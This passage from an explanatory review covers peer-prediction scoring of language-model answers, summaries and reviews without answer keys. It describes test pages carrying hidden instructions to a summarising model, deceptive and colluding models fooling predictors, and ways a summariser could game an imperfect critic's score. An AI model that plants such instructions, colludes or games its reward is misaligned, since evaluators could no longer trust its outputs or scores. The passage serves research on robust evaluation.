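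Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can work out the answer itself, so it gains little from another model's answer. A weak predictor has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

But larger predictors can do badly. The table shows how closely the scores of individual answers correlated with whether the answers were right:

| Size of judging model (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
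|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues say the correlations are low because a continuous score is being compared with a simple right or wrong. That could shrink a correlation but couldn't make it negative. They also report a correlation of 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy within each subject.

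The results by subject are less encouraging for summarisation. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and it was −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. Summaries have no answer key, but planted-fault tests could partly replace one.

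### Choosing sources for a summary

A summary can draw on several web pages, some of which may be wrong or written to mislead. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use peer prediction to decide which pages to include. To score a page, their system works through these steps:

1. A language model drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into separate claims.
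2. For each claim, a model records whether each page supports it, contradicts it or takes no position.
3. The page earns a score for how informatively its positions agree with those of the other pages.
4. The system drops pages with low scores and writes a new summary from the rest.

The score in the third step is how often the two pages agree on the same claim minus how often their positions match on different claims. Suppose two carefully written pages both support claims 1 and 3 and contradict claims 2 and 4, so they agree on all four. Pairing the first page's position on each claim with the second page's position on each of the other claims gives 12 combinations, and 4 of them match. The score is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Two pages that contradict all four claims also agree on every claim, but their positions match in all 12 combinations, so their score is zero.

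Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, a language model wrote seven pages: four accurate ones, a short but correct one, a deceptive one, and one that contained hidden instructions to the summarising model. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer:

| Method | Natural Questions (%) | ClashEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
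| Summarise all the pages | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Keep only claims that most pages support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Drop pages with low peer-prediction scores | 72.3 | 77.1 |

In a further test, four pages contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority agreement gave these pages the highest scores, and the resulting summaries were right only 9.5% of the time. With peer prediction, the four pages scored almost zero and the summaries were right 74.2% of the time. But this result depended on a lower pass mark, which Jiang and colleagues had cut from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The accurate pages averaged only about 0.03, so many of them would probably have failed too at 0.06.

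The accurate pages in the main tests were paraphrases of one passage, so they agreed with each other more than independently written pages would. Jiang and colleagues also tested 43 questions with real web pages and added hidden instructions to one inaccurate page per question. The summaries were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% when they used every page, a difference of about eight questions. The deceptive pages had an average score of 0.047, barely below the 0.049 average of the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages.

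The method can also exclude useful pages that say little about the other pages' claims. A page's expected score is proportional to the share of claims on which it takes a position. In the main tests, the short but correct pages averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions and 0.053 on ClashEval, both below the pass mark of 0.06. Jiang and colleagues say that their method doesn't penalise a page for adding a unique fact, which is true of the fact itself. But a page that is mostly about a ferry closure may be left out entirely if the others discuss the cost of a bridge.

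### Shared errors and habits

Two summaries can reveal a lot about each other either because both come from the article or because both writers make the same mistakes. If two models misread £12 million as £21 million, a critic that sees only their summaries may treat the matching figure as evidence that they share a source. If both always leave out the ferry closure, comparing their summaries won't show that anything is missing. Comparing responses works best when their errors are unrelated, as in the error-independence condition for graders that check an agent's memory.

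Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their references don't have to be excellent, but they must contain something that people originally wrote. If every reviewer submitted text by GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

Qiu and colleagues measured what happens when several models deceive at once. With four participants and a predictor of 7 billion parameters, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Honest answers also tended to score higher when the participants came from different model families, so the method doesn't simply reward similar wording. They prove that a large and varied group makes honesty close to the best strategy for each member, but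 only if the others are honest too. They leave collusion as an open problem.

The reply from Jiang and colleagues is more modest. If a claim appears on ten pages and its opposite appears on one equally credible page, the pages themselves give no reason to believe the single page. They suggest removing near-duplicates and giving more weight to sources with a good record. Both steps help against copied web pages, but neither would reveal a fact that every source omits.

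A shared habit may also have affected the summaries that Robertson and Koyejo tested, because GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all of them and also served as the critic. On CNN/DailyMail, its faithful summaries scored 0.70 and the human references 0.64. The references may have scored lower because they resembled the other summaries less, or because they were much shorter, averaging 43 words compared with 106. Using the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the critic on medical papers gave a similar separation between good and bad summaries, so the main result doesn't depend on using GPT-4o-mini as the critic.

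### Information that readers don't need

A summary that listed every name, date and sum of money in an article would be easy to match with other summaries but tedious to read. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a model could raise its score this way while its summaries got worse. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the model would be adding more details from the article. They suggest task-specific limits, such as a maximum length, and further quality checks.

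Adding falsehoods to a summary needn't remove any information either. The table gives average scores for CNN/DailyMail summaries. The critic and judge use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable:

| Summary | Critic | Judge with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Human reference | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| With invented hints of a conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 |
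| Low-effort | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| With altered facts | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The critic gave low scores to summaries with altered facts, which no longer matched the other summaries. But summaries with hints of a conspiracy scored almost as high as the human references, probably because they kept the real facts and added insinuations. The judge did even worse, scoring them far above the references. On reviews of research papers, the critic scored low-effort reviews higher (0.89) than human ones (0.82).

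Robertson and Koyejo reply that their score measures how much information a response shares with other responses, not whether it is correct. They recommend using it alongside expert judgement, not as a ranking on its own.

A developer also has to decide which information counts. Xu and colleagues had language models review the conference papers, then scored these reviews and human ones with GEM and GEM-S. Several large models scored higher than the human reviewers under GEM, and under GEM-S when it discounted only the abstract. When GEM-S also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had mentioned, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect the models were good at finding and repeating the authors' own points, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

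The same choice arises with summaries. A developer could give less credit for facts already in the headline, which would suit readers who have seen it. For readers who haven't, a fact from the headline may be the most important one in the summary.

### Real critics and ideal ones

The data-processing inequality applies to the true amount of shared information, not to a critic's estimate of it. Suppose an ideal critic would score a set of summaries at 0.9 and a real one scores them at 0.5. Moving names and dates to the front of each summary might raise the real critic's score to 0.6 without adding any information. A model trained on the critic's score could learn to do this whether or not it helps readers.

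The guarantee for GEM has a similar condition. Xu and colleagues prove that a more informative review scores at least as high as a less informative one, apart from an error ε. They assume that the language model's predictions are within ε of the true probabilities, by a standard distance measure, which they call a strong assumption. A developer has no direct way to find ε for real reviews. Changing the model from Llama-3.1-8B to a 70-billion-parameter version left the ranking of reviewers much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is some reassurance, but the two models belong to the same family and could share errors.

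The best evidence that such a score can withstand training comes from the experiment in which SmolLM-135M restored an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. But the larger model learned from a fixed set of answers that already had scores, so it could not discover new ways to raise its score. Training a summariser by reinforcement learning, with the critic's score as the reward, would be a harder test because the summariser could discover such ways.
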